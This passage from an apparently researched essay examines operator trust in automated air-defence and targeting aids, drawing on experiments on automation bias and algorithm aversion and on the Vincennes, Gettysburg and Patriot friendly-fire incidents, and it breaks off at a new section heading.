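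The group with only the ordinary map took an average of 17 seconds to report a change that happened while the map was visible, and 23 seconds to report one that had happened during an interruption. Another group, which could replay the missed period at 20 times normal speed, was slower, at 22 and 32 seconds, and reported only half of the changes. It still used the replay more than 30 times per scenario, which the researchers attribute to naive realism.

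A third tool put a red triangle on each aircraft that had changed. Participants who had it missed few changes but made more errors than anyone else, because the triangle didn't show what had changed and they had to guess. The most successful tool, CHEX (Change History EXplicit), logged each change in a table beside the map with the time, the aircraft and a short description. Selecting a row highlighted the aircraft on the map. Participants using CHEX missed no changes, and took about 1 second to report a change that happened in view and 10 seconds to report one that happened during an interruption.

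The experiment favoured CHEX because the table listed the changes that participants had to report, and reporting them was their only task. An operator on a warship also has to classify aircraft, answer the radio and help decide whether to shoot.

Researchers at Université Laval in Quebec therefore tested CHEX on people with more to do. In the first experiment of *Supporting dynamic change detection* (2016), 51 students defended a simulated ship. They classified aircraft from five cues, estimated how soon hostile ones would arrive, fired missiles at them, and had to notice when an aircraft they had already classified turned hostile. Students missed 14.9% of these changes with CHEX and 13.2% without it, which was not a significant difference. But the CHEX group let significantly more hostile aircraft hit the ship, and rated the mental load higher (7.2 against 6.3 out of 10).

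An eye tracker showed that the CHEX group looked at the table only about 2% of the time. Both groups looked at nearly nine in ten of the changes within 15 seconds, but the students with CHEX were more likely to look at a change without registering it. The researchers think the table used up attention the students needed to understand what they saw. An operator can therefore miss a track even when the software leaves it visible.

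In a second experiment, 39 other students had the same table but only had to report aircraft that turned hostile. This time CHEX reduced missed changes and mental load, as it had in 2005.

The two studies are less contradictory than they look, because they differed in the version of CHEX they used as well as in the number of tasks. The Laval version logged every change, important or not, and made no sound. Each four-minute scenario contained 33 changes, only eight of them critical, so busy students had to filter the log themselves. The 2005 version listed only significant changes and announced each with a pop. A shorter log might well have helped the busy students too. The Laval researchers suggest moving the most important entries to the top, but point out that automatic ranking would make its own mistakes.

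### The cost of a highlighted target

Highlighting draws attention to marked targets and away from everything else, although it seems the safest method because it removes nothing from the picture. Yeh and Wickens measured this effect in *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001). Sixteen military personnel piloted an unmanned aircraft and searched for targets camouflaged in the terrain. The software marked some targets with cues, which were either always right or right 75% of the time.

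The cues helped people find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were weaker when the cues were less reliable. In her dissertation, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, Yeh (2000) likewise found that people more often noticed an unexpected target that appeared with a marked object when the cues were only partly reliable.

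Making a cue more accurate reduces ordinary mistakes but may also make operators worse at noticing whatever the cue doesn't cover. Deliberately making the cue less accurate would be a poor solution, since wrong cues also do harm. But a trial should at least count marked and unmarked targets separately, because a single average can hide the loss, as it did with the 200 tracks.

The experiment also varied how realistic the terrain looked. More realistic images led people to rely more on the cues when the cues were reliable, although Yeh's dissertation found that realism had no direct influence on trust. Pak and colleagues found a similar split between reliance and trust in older people. How realistic the terrain looks has no bearing on whether a cue is right, so the extra reliance was harmless here only because the cues were good.

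Sixteen people is a small sample, and the displays are about 25 years old. But the limit is in human attention, so newer hardware doesn't remove it. *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023), an experiment in which 56 people searched with imperfect cues in an augmented-reality headset, raises the same concern in its title.

### Filters that adapt to the operator

A fixed filter hides as much on a quiet night as during an attack. An adaptive interface would filter more when the operator is busy and less when there is time to look around. In *Visualizing AI-Supported Adaptivity in Command and Control Interfaces*, Hallenberg and Palmgren (2025) developed three designs of this kind with the Swedish defence company Saab: a filter, a prioritised list of targets and an adaptive view. They got feedback on all three from people with operational experience, but they went on to test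 only the filter under low and high workload.

Under low workload, participants had similar performance and situational awareness with and without the filter, but felt more in control without it. Under high workload, they performed better, had better situational awareness and felt more in control with the filter.

That pattern makes sense because filtering helps when the operator would otherwise miss many threats. In the invented example, the filter helped because the operator could find only 70% of threats in the full picture. An operator with enough time to find 95% of them would find 9.5 of the 10 without the filter and 8.6 with it.

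But the test used no AI. Hallenberg and Palmgren carried out the software's decisions by hand, so the results concern how a filter affects an operator, not how often a trained model would hide the wrong track. The operator's greater feeling of control is also only partly reassuring, because people can feel in full control when the picture lacks something important. With an adaptive filter, an empty patch of map may mean that nothing is there or that the filter has just become stricter. A running count of hidden tracks would at least help the operator judge which is more likely.

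Information can also be effectively hidden when it is only a mouse movement away. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* tested two ways to show the uncertainty in software's identification of targets on a command map: a permanent label, and a dot that revealed the probability when the user hovered over it. Users had the best situational awareness with the labels, which kept all the relevant probabilities in view. The sample was small, but the result fits the Navy experiments in which people were slower when they had to point at an aircraft to see its altitude.

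### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was in a gunfight with Iranian boats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, and the ship's crew believed it was an F-14 fighter coming to attack them.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official investigation, which compared the crew's accounts with data recorded by Aegis, the ship's combat system. The data showed that the airliner had climbed steadily since take-off and was still climbing, at about 12,000 feet, when the ship fired. Yet in the last minutes members of the crew had reported that it was descending towards them.

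The system had measured the altitude correctly, but the crew couldn't easily see it. The large screens that the captain and his senior officers watched didn't show altitude, so an operator had to read it as a number at a console and compare successive readings. The Johns Hopkins prototype was later meant to remove this task. The investigators recommended making altitude available on the large screens.

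The crew also misidentified the aircraft. The airliner was transmitting a civilian code, but an operator reported a military one. The investigators thought he had probably left his query marker over the airfield after the airliner had flown on, and so mistook a real reply from a military aircraft there for the airliner's.

The investigation concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part. Once people had heard "F-14", they fitted later reports to it. This account is plausible, and anyone who read the display carefully could have found the correct altitude. But it somewhat understates the designers' responsibility, because a display that requires mental subtraction during a gunfight makes this kind of distortion easier.

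American Homefront Project (2025) quotes an analyst named Wills, who draws the lesson that "what you see on the screen can sometimes be deceptive". For altitude, the problem was information that the main screens left out. Aegis was highly automated for its time, but it followed rules that engineers had written, and people made the identification and decided to fire, so this was not a failure of AI.

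The Navy responded with a research programme on tactical decisions under stress, called TADMUS. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System*, by Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, describes one result, a prototype display designed around how people actually make such decisions. They either recognise a familiar situation or look for an explanation that fits the evidence.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

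Early on 22 December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, the Gettysburg, fired two missiles at American F/A-18 jets that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. The Houthis in Yemen had been firing drones and missiles at the carrier group, and the cruiser's crew had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile.

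The crew in the cruiser's combat information centre changed shifts while the jets were returning. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators didn't know that the friend-or-foe system was malfunctioning, and the jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that observers on the cruiser believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

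Several pieces of equipment had failed or were giving less information than usual. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigation on friend-or-foe data that was out of date or did not match up with CEC. DOT&E describes CEC as a network that fuses a ship's own sensor data with other units' data to build tracks. Link 16, the data link that connects the ships and jets, had been down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and a radar aircraft overhead was having radar problems.

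A hidden fault of this kind is dangerous because the operator may not know how much an aircraft's silence means. The 32% probability in the first section that a silent aircraft was hostile assumed that the ship could receive answers. If the ship's equipment loses half of them at random, the probability falls to about 8%. If it loses all of them, silence carries no information and the probability stays at 5%, the share of hostile aircraft on the route. The operator may see the same "unknown" symbol in all three cases, so the symbol should also show whether the friend-or-foe system is working.

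The equipment was only part of the problem. The investigation found that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given the "totality of information" available to him. He had low situational awareness, and his team could not help him regain it. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that investigators also criticised the crew for missing warning signs, not voicing concerns, and relying too heavily on the ship's technology. Air Force Times quotes their phrase "expectation and false belief" for the assumption that the friend-or-foe system and Link 16 were working.

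Training and procedure had left the crew badly prepared to question what they saw. The Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group on only 7 of the previous 45 days and had not helped plan that day's strikes on Yemen. Planners had not sent the air-defence briefing to every unit involved. Watchstanders had not properly reported the equipment faults up the chain of command. After the first report of an engagement, the battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes, although the carrier group's lawyer had noticed blue tracks, which mark friendly forces, where others had identified a missile.

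The Navy's public summary gives a misleading impression if read alone. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of joint training, of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and of cohesion in the group, but doesn't mention the faulty equipment. Navy officers told reporters, including The War Zone's, that the friend-or-foe problem was not confined to cruisers, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting faults in Aegis.

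None of the published findings attributes the error to machine learning. But a trained classifier that used the friend-or-foe replies would have had the same gap in its data. Unless its designers had also given it information about the state of the equipment, it could easily have scored the returning jets as suspicious and ranked them near the top of the list.

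## Why do operators accept wrong advice from a machine?

Investigators criticised the Gettysburg's crew for over-relying on technology. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias and have studied it since the 1990s, at first mainly among pilots. Their experiments explain fairly well why people stop checking a machine. But operators also reject sound advice, sometimes from the same machine, and a useful explanation has to cover both.

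### The cockpit experiments

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who flew a simple simulated flight with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions to people who flew it without one. Half of the 80 student volunteers had the computer, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The researchers told the students that the computer was very reliable but not perfect, and that the instruments were always right. Students who had the computer could therefore catch all its mistakes by checking the instruments.

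Students who had the aid made more errors of omission, responding to only 59% of the events it failed to report, while students without it responded to 97% of the same events. Those with the aid also made errors of commission, following its wrong recommendations in about 65% of cases although the instruments contradicted them.

The experiment is good evidence that people with an aid check other information less, but weaker evidence that aids do harm overall. Students working alone missed only about 3% of events, so an aid could hardly improve their results. An operator facing hundreds of tracks may miss far more without help.

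Professionals made the same mistakes. In a 1998 study, Mosier and three colleagues had pilots of modern computerised airliners fly simulator scenarios, one of which included a false engine-fire message that no other indication supported. All the pilots who received the message shut the engine down. Most of them later remembered seeing at least one other sign of fire, so they must have filled in the evidence that a real fire would have produced.

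The researchers told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not they had been told this, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. A sense of responsibility may make people careful, or careful people may be more likely to report one.

Skitka and Mosier thought of automation bias as a mental shortcut in which people follow the machine because that takes less effort than weighing the evidence. In their 2010 review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that attention matters as much as judgment. They connected automation bias with complacency, the tendency to monitor a reliable machine too little when other tasks compete for attention. On their account, an operator can make an omission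 error without believing the machine is infallible, because an operator who is busy with other tasks doesn't see the failure.

### How checking stops

On their account, a wrong label on an aircraft could get past an operator in four steps:

1. **Reliable experience.** The software labels many aircraft correctly, and the operator's checks find nothing wrong.
2. **Less checking.** Each check takes time from the radio or from other tracks, so the operator makes fewer of them.
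3. **Looking without processing.** A wrong label appears. The operator glances at the aircraft's altitude and route but doesn't register that they contradict it.
4. **Acceptance.** The operator acts on the label and, unless something goes visibly wrong, counts it as another success.

A run of successes is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If a classifier has been right 30 times in a row, the operator has fair grounds for thinking that its error rate is below 10%, because a classifier that is wrong one time in ten would manage this only about 4% of the time. Ruling out an error rate of 1% with about the same confidence takes 300 correct labels in a row. Even then, the labels count as evidence only if the operator found out that each was correct, and they are weak evidence of how the classifier will perform in conditions that haven't come up yet.

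Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh measured the second step in 1993. Their participants steered and managed fuel in a simulated aircraft while automation monitored the engines. People caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. When monitoring the engines was their only task, they missed very few. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer simulation of learning that reproduces the effect of varying reliability and the benefit of occasionally handing the task back to the operator. Ordinary learning may therefore be enough to produce complacency, without any special reverence for machines.

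Neville Moray, who studied how people monitor instruments, objected that a sensible person will rarely check a source that is nearly always right if checking takes time from something more urgent. That person will occasionally miss a failure. To call someone complacent, researchers have to show that the person checked less often than they should have, but many experiments show only that the person missed something. The objection is sound, and it means that whoever decided how many other tasks the operator would have shares responsibility for missed failures.

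It applies less well to the third step, in which people do check and still get it wrong. Manzey and his colleagues ran experiments with a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft, in which an aid eventually gave a false diagnosis. Some of the people who accepted the diagnosis had called up the readings that disproved it. Similarly, some of the busy students at Université Laval looked at a changed aircraft without registering the change. Logging whether an operator opened the relevant window doesn't measure whether the operator took in what it showed.

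The kind of failure also matters. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues let people in a process-control simulation get used to an aid that was always right, then made it fail. The aid disappeared for one group and gave a wrong diagnosis to another, and the wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy much more. People know they have to think for themselves when an aid disappears, but they may not realise this when it is wrong, because the wrong answer looks just like the earlier right ones.

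Experts can also accept wrong advice, because their expertise often comes from long experience of the machine being right. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in both experienced and inexperienced people, and concluded that simple practice didn't cure complacency. Experts know better what would be abnormal, so they should do well when they actually check. But years at a console don't protect operators if the console was hardly ever wrong in that time, or if nobody told them when it was.

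Adding a second person may not solve the problem. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss what the automation missed and to follow its wrong directives. Two people who check independently miss less than one does, so the crews were evidently not checking independently. Each person may have assumed that the other was watching, or both may have waited for the same prompt.

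Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission in that study but not errors of omission. This makes sense, because an operator who has learned to doubt messages has nothing to doubt when a message is missing. To catch omissions, the operator has to check the raw picture on a schedule.

### Experiments closer to command

In 2007 Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Parasuraman tested imperfect aids in a "sensor to shooter" simulation. Eighteen participants had only seconds to pair each enemy target with a friendly unit that could attack it. One aid only organised the relevant information, such as distances. Three others also recommended pairings, from a full ranked list to a single best choice. The aids were right either 80% or 60% of the time.

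Reliable advice made people faster. When aids that were 80% reliable gave wrong output, the three that recommended pairings reduced accuracy more than the one that only organised information. At 60% reliability, wrong output from either kind did harm. The difference at 80% probably arose because someone given only organised information still has to compare the options and may notice an error. The experiment had 18 participants, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but the findings are directly relevant to Maven's weapon recommendations. They also suggest that good but imperfect recommendations need the most care, because people have stopped checking them.

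Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, warned in 2004 that once a computer offers a solution, people tend not to look for information that contradicts it, and that this automation bias gets worse when time is short. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* she accepts that full automation often suits rigid tasks with a low probability of failure. Command in a changing situation doesn't fit that description, and she treats the degree of automation as a social and ethical choice as well as a technical one. A designer who shows an officer one recommended strike and an "approve" button influences how responsible the officer will feel for the strike.

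Experience with AI also changes how people respond to its advice. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a target-identification task. Participants made an identification, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice. Those with a little more experience were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people with the most experience.

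Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. If the same pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could do more harm than good by making them comfortable with a system before they know its faults. But the survey compared different people at one time rather than following the same people as they learned. People who know a lot about AI also differ from others in many other ways, so the curve can't show what a course would do.

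Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, repeated the experiment with cadets at the US Army academy at West Point. They thought cadets might either rely on AI too much, because modern combat rewards speed, or rely on it less than the public does, because of their training. The results fit the second prediction better. The 236 cadets were less prone to distorted judgments and had better-calibrated trust in the algorithm than 702 members of the public of similar age and education.

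That is encouraging, but the comparison has weaknesses. The cadets took the survey in May 2025, while the public had taken it by mid-2023, and many people of the cadets' age started using chatbots in between. The cadets were at an American academy, whereas the public sample came from all nine countries. Only 45% of the invited cadets completed the survey, and they may have been the more conscientious ones. Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that training made the difference. The cadets were also answering a 12-minute survey for a small bonus in course marks, so they faced none of the pressure that was supposed to make officers defer to a machine.

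The best-known work on serving officers measures their attitudes. In Brookings' *Trust but verify*, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College describes how he varied nine attributes of AI-enhanced weapons and asked service members how willing they would be to work with them. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), he reported that officers can approve of such technologies without trusting them, and called this a serious problem. This is a clear case of reliance differing from trust. An officer who approves a system out of duty, or because they expect rivals to have it, may then use it without the confidence to overrule it, or may quietly ignore it.

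Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, turned from the battlefield to strategic decisions, such as those in an escalating crisis. He surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, again describing systems whose features varied at random. The officers' trust depended on a mixture of technical, operational and oversight considerations, so this group at least didn't accept or reject AI wholesale. However, Lushenko ran the survey in October 2023, before most officers could have used anything like the present Maven, and their survey answers may not predict which systems they would follow in practice.

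In most of these survey experiments, participants either gave their own answer first or had no console. On a real air-defence screen, the machine's label usually appears before the operator has formed a view. The experiments therefore probably understate how much a label shapes what an operator sees.

### When operators reject good advice

The largest recent study of soldiers found the opposite of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested a detailed replica of a real AI targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong "algorithmic aversion", a reluctance to accept advice because it came from an algorithm, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. The aversion shrank when the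 system included explanations with its advice.

This seems to conflict with reports from the war in Gaza that operators approved suggestions from Lavender, a system that listed suspected combatants, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues dispute these reports. They think the accounts of decisions in seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's output reflected the confidence levels that commanders had agreed to accept. But the reports and the experimental findings could both be true. A soldier in an experiment considers a handful of strikes without a queue, knows that researchers are watching, and has no commander asking for more targets. The same soldier might approve nearly everything in a headquarters with a long list and an agreed confidence threshold.

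Aversion to an algorithm is also only a mistake if its advice was good enough to follow. A person who hesitates over a strike that could kill many civilians may be responding properly to the stakes. Suppose there is no time to collect more evidence, and p is the probability that the machine's label is right. Acting on the label then does less expected harm than holding back if

p / (1 − p) > harm of acting wrongly / harm of wrongly holding back

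A label that is right 80% of the time is four times as likely to be right as wrong. An operator should accept it if a wrong shot is less than four times as bad as a missed threat. That could well be true for a missile flying towards the operator's own unit, but not for a suspected fighter in a block of flats, where the army could wait a day. The same operator can therefore be right to accept the label in one case and reject it in the other, so a single acceptance rate can't show whether an army trusts AI too much.

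False alarms cause a clearer kind of disuse. Suppose 10 of 1,000 aircraft are hostile, and an alarm goes off for 95% of the hostile ones and 5% of the others. On average, it goes off for 9.5 hostile and 49.5 harmless aircraft, so about 16% of alarms are true. In experiments, many people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true. An operator who did this, and couldn't tell true alarms from false ones, would investigate 16% of them and find about 1.5 of the 10 hostile aircraft.

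Only about 1 in 1,900 of the aircraft that set off no alarm is hostile, so operators quickly learn that silence is safe. They therefore learn both to ignore the device's alarms and to stop looking when it is quiet. Designers can reduce one problem by moving the alarm threshold, but this makes the other worse.

Researchers disagree about whether false alarms or missed events do more harm. Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley found in 2007 that false alarms did more harm overall, partly because they also made people doubt the system when it was silent. *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) reports a weak trend the other way. Controllers in the experiment detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable automation, but did significantly worse when it was imperfect, and somewhat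 worse when it missed conflicts than when it raised false alarms. Perhaps false alarms do less harm in this setting because controllers can already see the traffic and quickly dismiss them.

The controllers also felt more confident about working without the automation after using an imperfect version of it. This fits John Lee and Moray's 1994 finding that people tended to hand a task to automation when they trusted it more than themselves, and to take it back when they trusted themselves more. Whether operators accept a machine's advice therefore depends on their confidence in themselves as well as on the machine's record. A nervous newcomer may follow an aid that an experienced operator with the same information ignores, and if the aid is more accurate than either of them, the experienced operator will make more mistakes.

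Some people ignore a machine's advice rather than consider it and reject it. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield* describes an experiment that put participants into realistic simulations and recorded whether they used lethal force. The researchers had noticed that most work in the field assumes people will at least consider what the software tells them, but their findings suggested that people may not always do so.

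Kahn and colleagues count the Vincennes as a case of rejected advice, writing that Aegis correctly identified the Iranian aircraft as an airliner and that the crew overrode it. This goes further than the official investigation, which found that the crew had misread or misreported correct data. Misreading a number is different from considering and rejecting the machine's judgment. If the crew already believed they were repeating what Aegis showed, telling them to trust it more would not have helped.

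Which way people err depends on how reliable the machine has seemed, how confident they are in their own judgement, and how long a check would take. It also depends on which mistake their organisation punishes. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people generally blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. This should make an operator hesitate before firing. A missile-defence unit has good reason to train that hesitation out of its crews, as the US Army did with Patriot.

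### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In its semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot; in automatic mode, the system fires unless the operator stops it. Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. Writers on automation bias often use these incidents as their main military example.

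The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the fullest official account of the first shootdown. At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The Patriot crew queried the aircraft electronically, got no answer, and fired in self-defence. Both men on board the Tornado died.

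The jet's friend-or-foe equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered every such weapon in the world, not just those Iraq was thought to have, and the jet matched them as it descended to land. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring unit and lacked a wider picture of the traffic around them.

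When the crew's electronic query got no reply, that did not independently confirm the label, because the software had already used the lack of a reply as one of the characteristics for classifying a track as a hostile missile. The lack of a reply was also weak evidence. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted friend-or-foe system had "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many earlier exercises.

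The British inquiry found signs of too much trust. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training hadn't concentrated on recognising false alarms. If this crew had delayed, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The inquiry put the time available at about a minute, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, led a study of the incidents for the Army. The inquiry's figure is probably the better one, though, because it had the aircraft's data recorder and the witness statements. A minute would have given the crew time to watch the track a little longer before deciding whether to follow the label, which 10 seconds would hardly have allowed.

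After the Tornado, commanders no longer trusted automatic mode on its own. They had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that the system couldn't fire until someone made the launchers ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how, on 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor searched for the missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

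Automation bias explains little of this. On Hawley's account, the officer hadn't decided to fire, so he wasn't accepting a recommendation to do so. He either didn't know or had forgotten what his order would do in that mode. The standby rule made the order dangerous, and commanders had introduced that rule out of distrust, to get a second look. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports a harsher official finding, that soldiers had violated launch procedures. An Army board also wanted the officer reprimanded because he could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, and that the crews had done what they had been trained to do.

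Not every crew trusted Patriot blindly. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who was with a battery during the war, said in *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004) that operators saw nonexistent ballistic missiles on their screens, sometimes saw friendly aircraft labelled as missiles, and wondered what was real. Such an operator may have no confidence in the label and still fire, because the consequences of ignoring a real missile are too serious.

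Hawley puts automation bias at the end of a long chain of causes. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers didn't fully fix the problem and the crews' training didn't cover it. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army cut the training and experience of its crews, who practised what its own board of inquiry called "rote drills". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills in following other air traffic had weakened. Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he has some interest in seeing the incidents as confirmation, but the Defense Science Board and the British inquiry independently reached similar conclusions about training and trust.

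Patriot's record also shows how reasonable people could come to trust the system too much. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft roughly once in 20,000 flights, which sounds excellent. But US units fired in only 11 engagements, nine against real ballistic missiles and two that hit friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were wrong. Only the second rate helps a crew judge how far to believe a label that calls for firing. Even that rate makes the anti-radiation label look too reliable, because all nine correct engagements were against ballistic missiles. The anti-radiation label led to one engagement, in which Patriot mistakenly shot down the Tornado. Crews had learned to extend the trust Patriot earned by classifying ballistic missiles to its anti-radiation label.

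On this evidence, automation bias explains why nobody waited before firing on the Tornado, but it wasn't enough by itself to cause the loss. Tighter classification criteria, a working transponder or a proper link to headquarters would each probably have saved the aircraft, even with the same trusting crew. A more sceptical crew might also have saved it, but only by holding fire for most of a minute against what looked like a missile aimed at them. With the F/A-18, better-informed scepticism about the track could have helped, but a control that worked as the officer expected would have been a more direct remedy.

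After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force went to the other extreme and barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless it approved each shot. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that, so the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war. It did no harm only because, by luck, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop. He still thinks a high degree of automation is necessary against a mass missile attack, in which operators who trust the system too little could be overwhelmed.

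The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, along with changes to the software, displays and training. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software and a larger command team that were meant to provide that involvement and control. Hawley reports that the unit completed its training events without reaching the required performance, and that friendly-fire engagements, and conditions like those that had led to them in Iraq, were still "all-too-frequent" during the test.

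## Does machine assistance lower workload without loss of situational awareness?

An officer who classifies an aircraft by hand looks up its height, speed, route and transponder replies. If software classifies the aircraft, the officer saves that effort but doesn't learn those facts. If the classification turns out to be wrong ten minutes later, the officer has to look them up then, when the aircraft is much closer.

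Effective automation reduces the operator's effort, but it also removes some of the activity that keeps the operator informed. An overloaded operator may still end up better informed, because someone with forty aircraft to classify can't learn much about any of them. Most research on this trade-off comes from factories, cockpits and laboratory games. The newest trials with command staff have mainly measured the software's speed.

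### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) set out the classic argument, using industrial plants as her example. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) explain in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that an irony, in her sense, is a solution that increases a problem instead of reducing it. Designers automate a process partly because they regard its operators as slow and unreliable. But they leave those operators every task they don't know how to automate, usually monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

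Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at taking over control. Operators who rarely run the plant by hand get out of practice, yet they have to step in when something unusual has happened and the job needs more skill than normal. They also know less about the state of the plant. Operators who controlled a process by hand built up a picture of it over a shift, and came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it before they took over. An emergency may not give someone who has only been watching that much time to catch up.

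Monitoring is also hard. People can't pay effective attention for much more than half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. If the computer was given the task because it can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, the person can't follow its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

The point about checking applies most directly to the command systems of 2026, since no officer can repeat by hand a ranking of 200 tracks. The limit on attention matters on a quiet night watch but much less during an attack, when operators have too much to do. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because operators so rarely have to step in. The US Army instead cut training for its Patriot crews after the 1991 Gulf War.

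### Testing the trade-off

In 1999 Mica Endsley and the engineer David Kaber tested how much it matters which part of a task software takes over. They divided control into four functions: monitoring the display, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. They defined ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automated, by giving each function to the person, the computer or both. Thirty people tried various levels while clearing moving targets from a screen, in a simulation much like the one in the Coventry voice experiment. Sometimes the automation failed and they had to carry on by hand.

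Participants performed best when the computer carried out the choices, but only while it worked. After a failure, people who had not been carrying out the choices themselves recovered less well. When the computer selected the option, participants had a lower workload and better situational awareness, but performed only slightly better. So handing one demanding function to a computer can leave a person more attention for the rest of the situation, and a lower workload doesn't always reduce awareness.

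Another result, relevant to today's planning tools, was that performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did it alone. Comparing two sets of options probably took too long for the fast-moving game. Staff planning an operation over several days would have more time for the comparison than an air-defence crew would.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined data from 18 experiments and compared conditions by degree of automation. The degree rises when software acts at a later stage (for example, when it recommends an action as well as labelling aircraft) or does more of the work within a stage. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situational awareness got worse, as did performance when the automation failed. These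 losses were most likely when the software recommended or chose actions rather than only analysing information. Maven recommends weapons, which puts it in the riskier group.

Not all 18 experiments measured all four outcomes, so the finding on awareness rests on fewer than 18. The workload benefit also isn't universal. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) note that some earlier studies found workload less suitable in partly automated cars than in manual driving, while others found it about the same.

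Whether the trade is worth making depends on how often the automation fails. Suppose more automation raises an operator's success rate from 90% to 95% in routine cases, but lowers it from 70% to 40% when the software is wrong. If f is the share of cases in which the software is wrong, the gains and losses are equal when

5 × (1 − f) = 30 × f

which gives f = 1/7, or about 14%. Software that is wrong less often than that improves the average. But if a mistake during a failure does ten times as much harm as a routine one, the break-even point falls to about 1.6%.

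### Can a better display weaken the trade-off?

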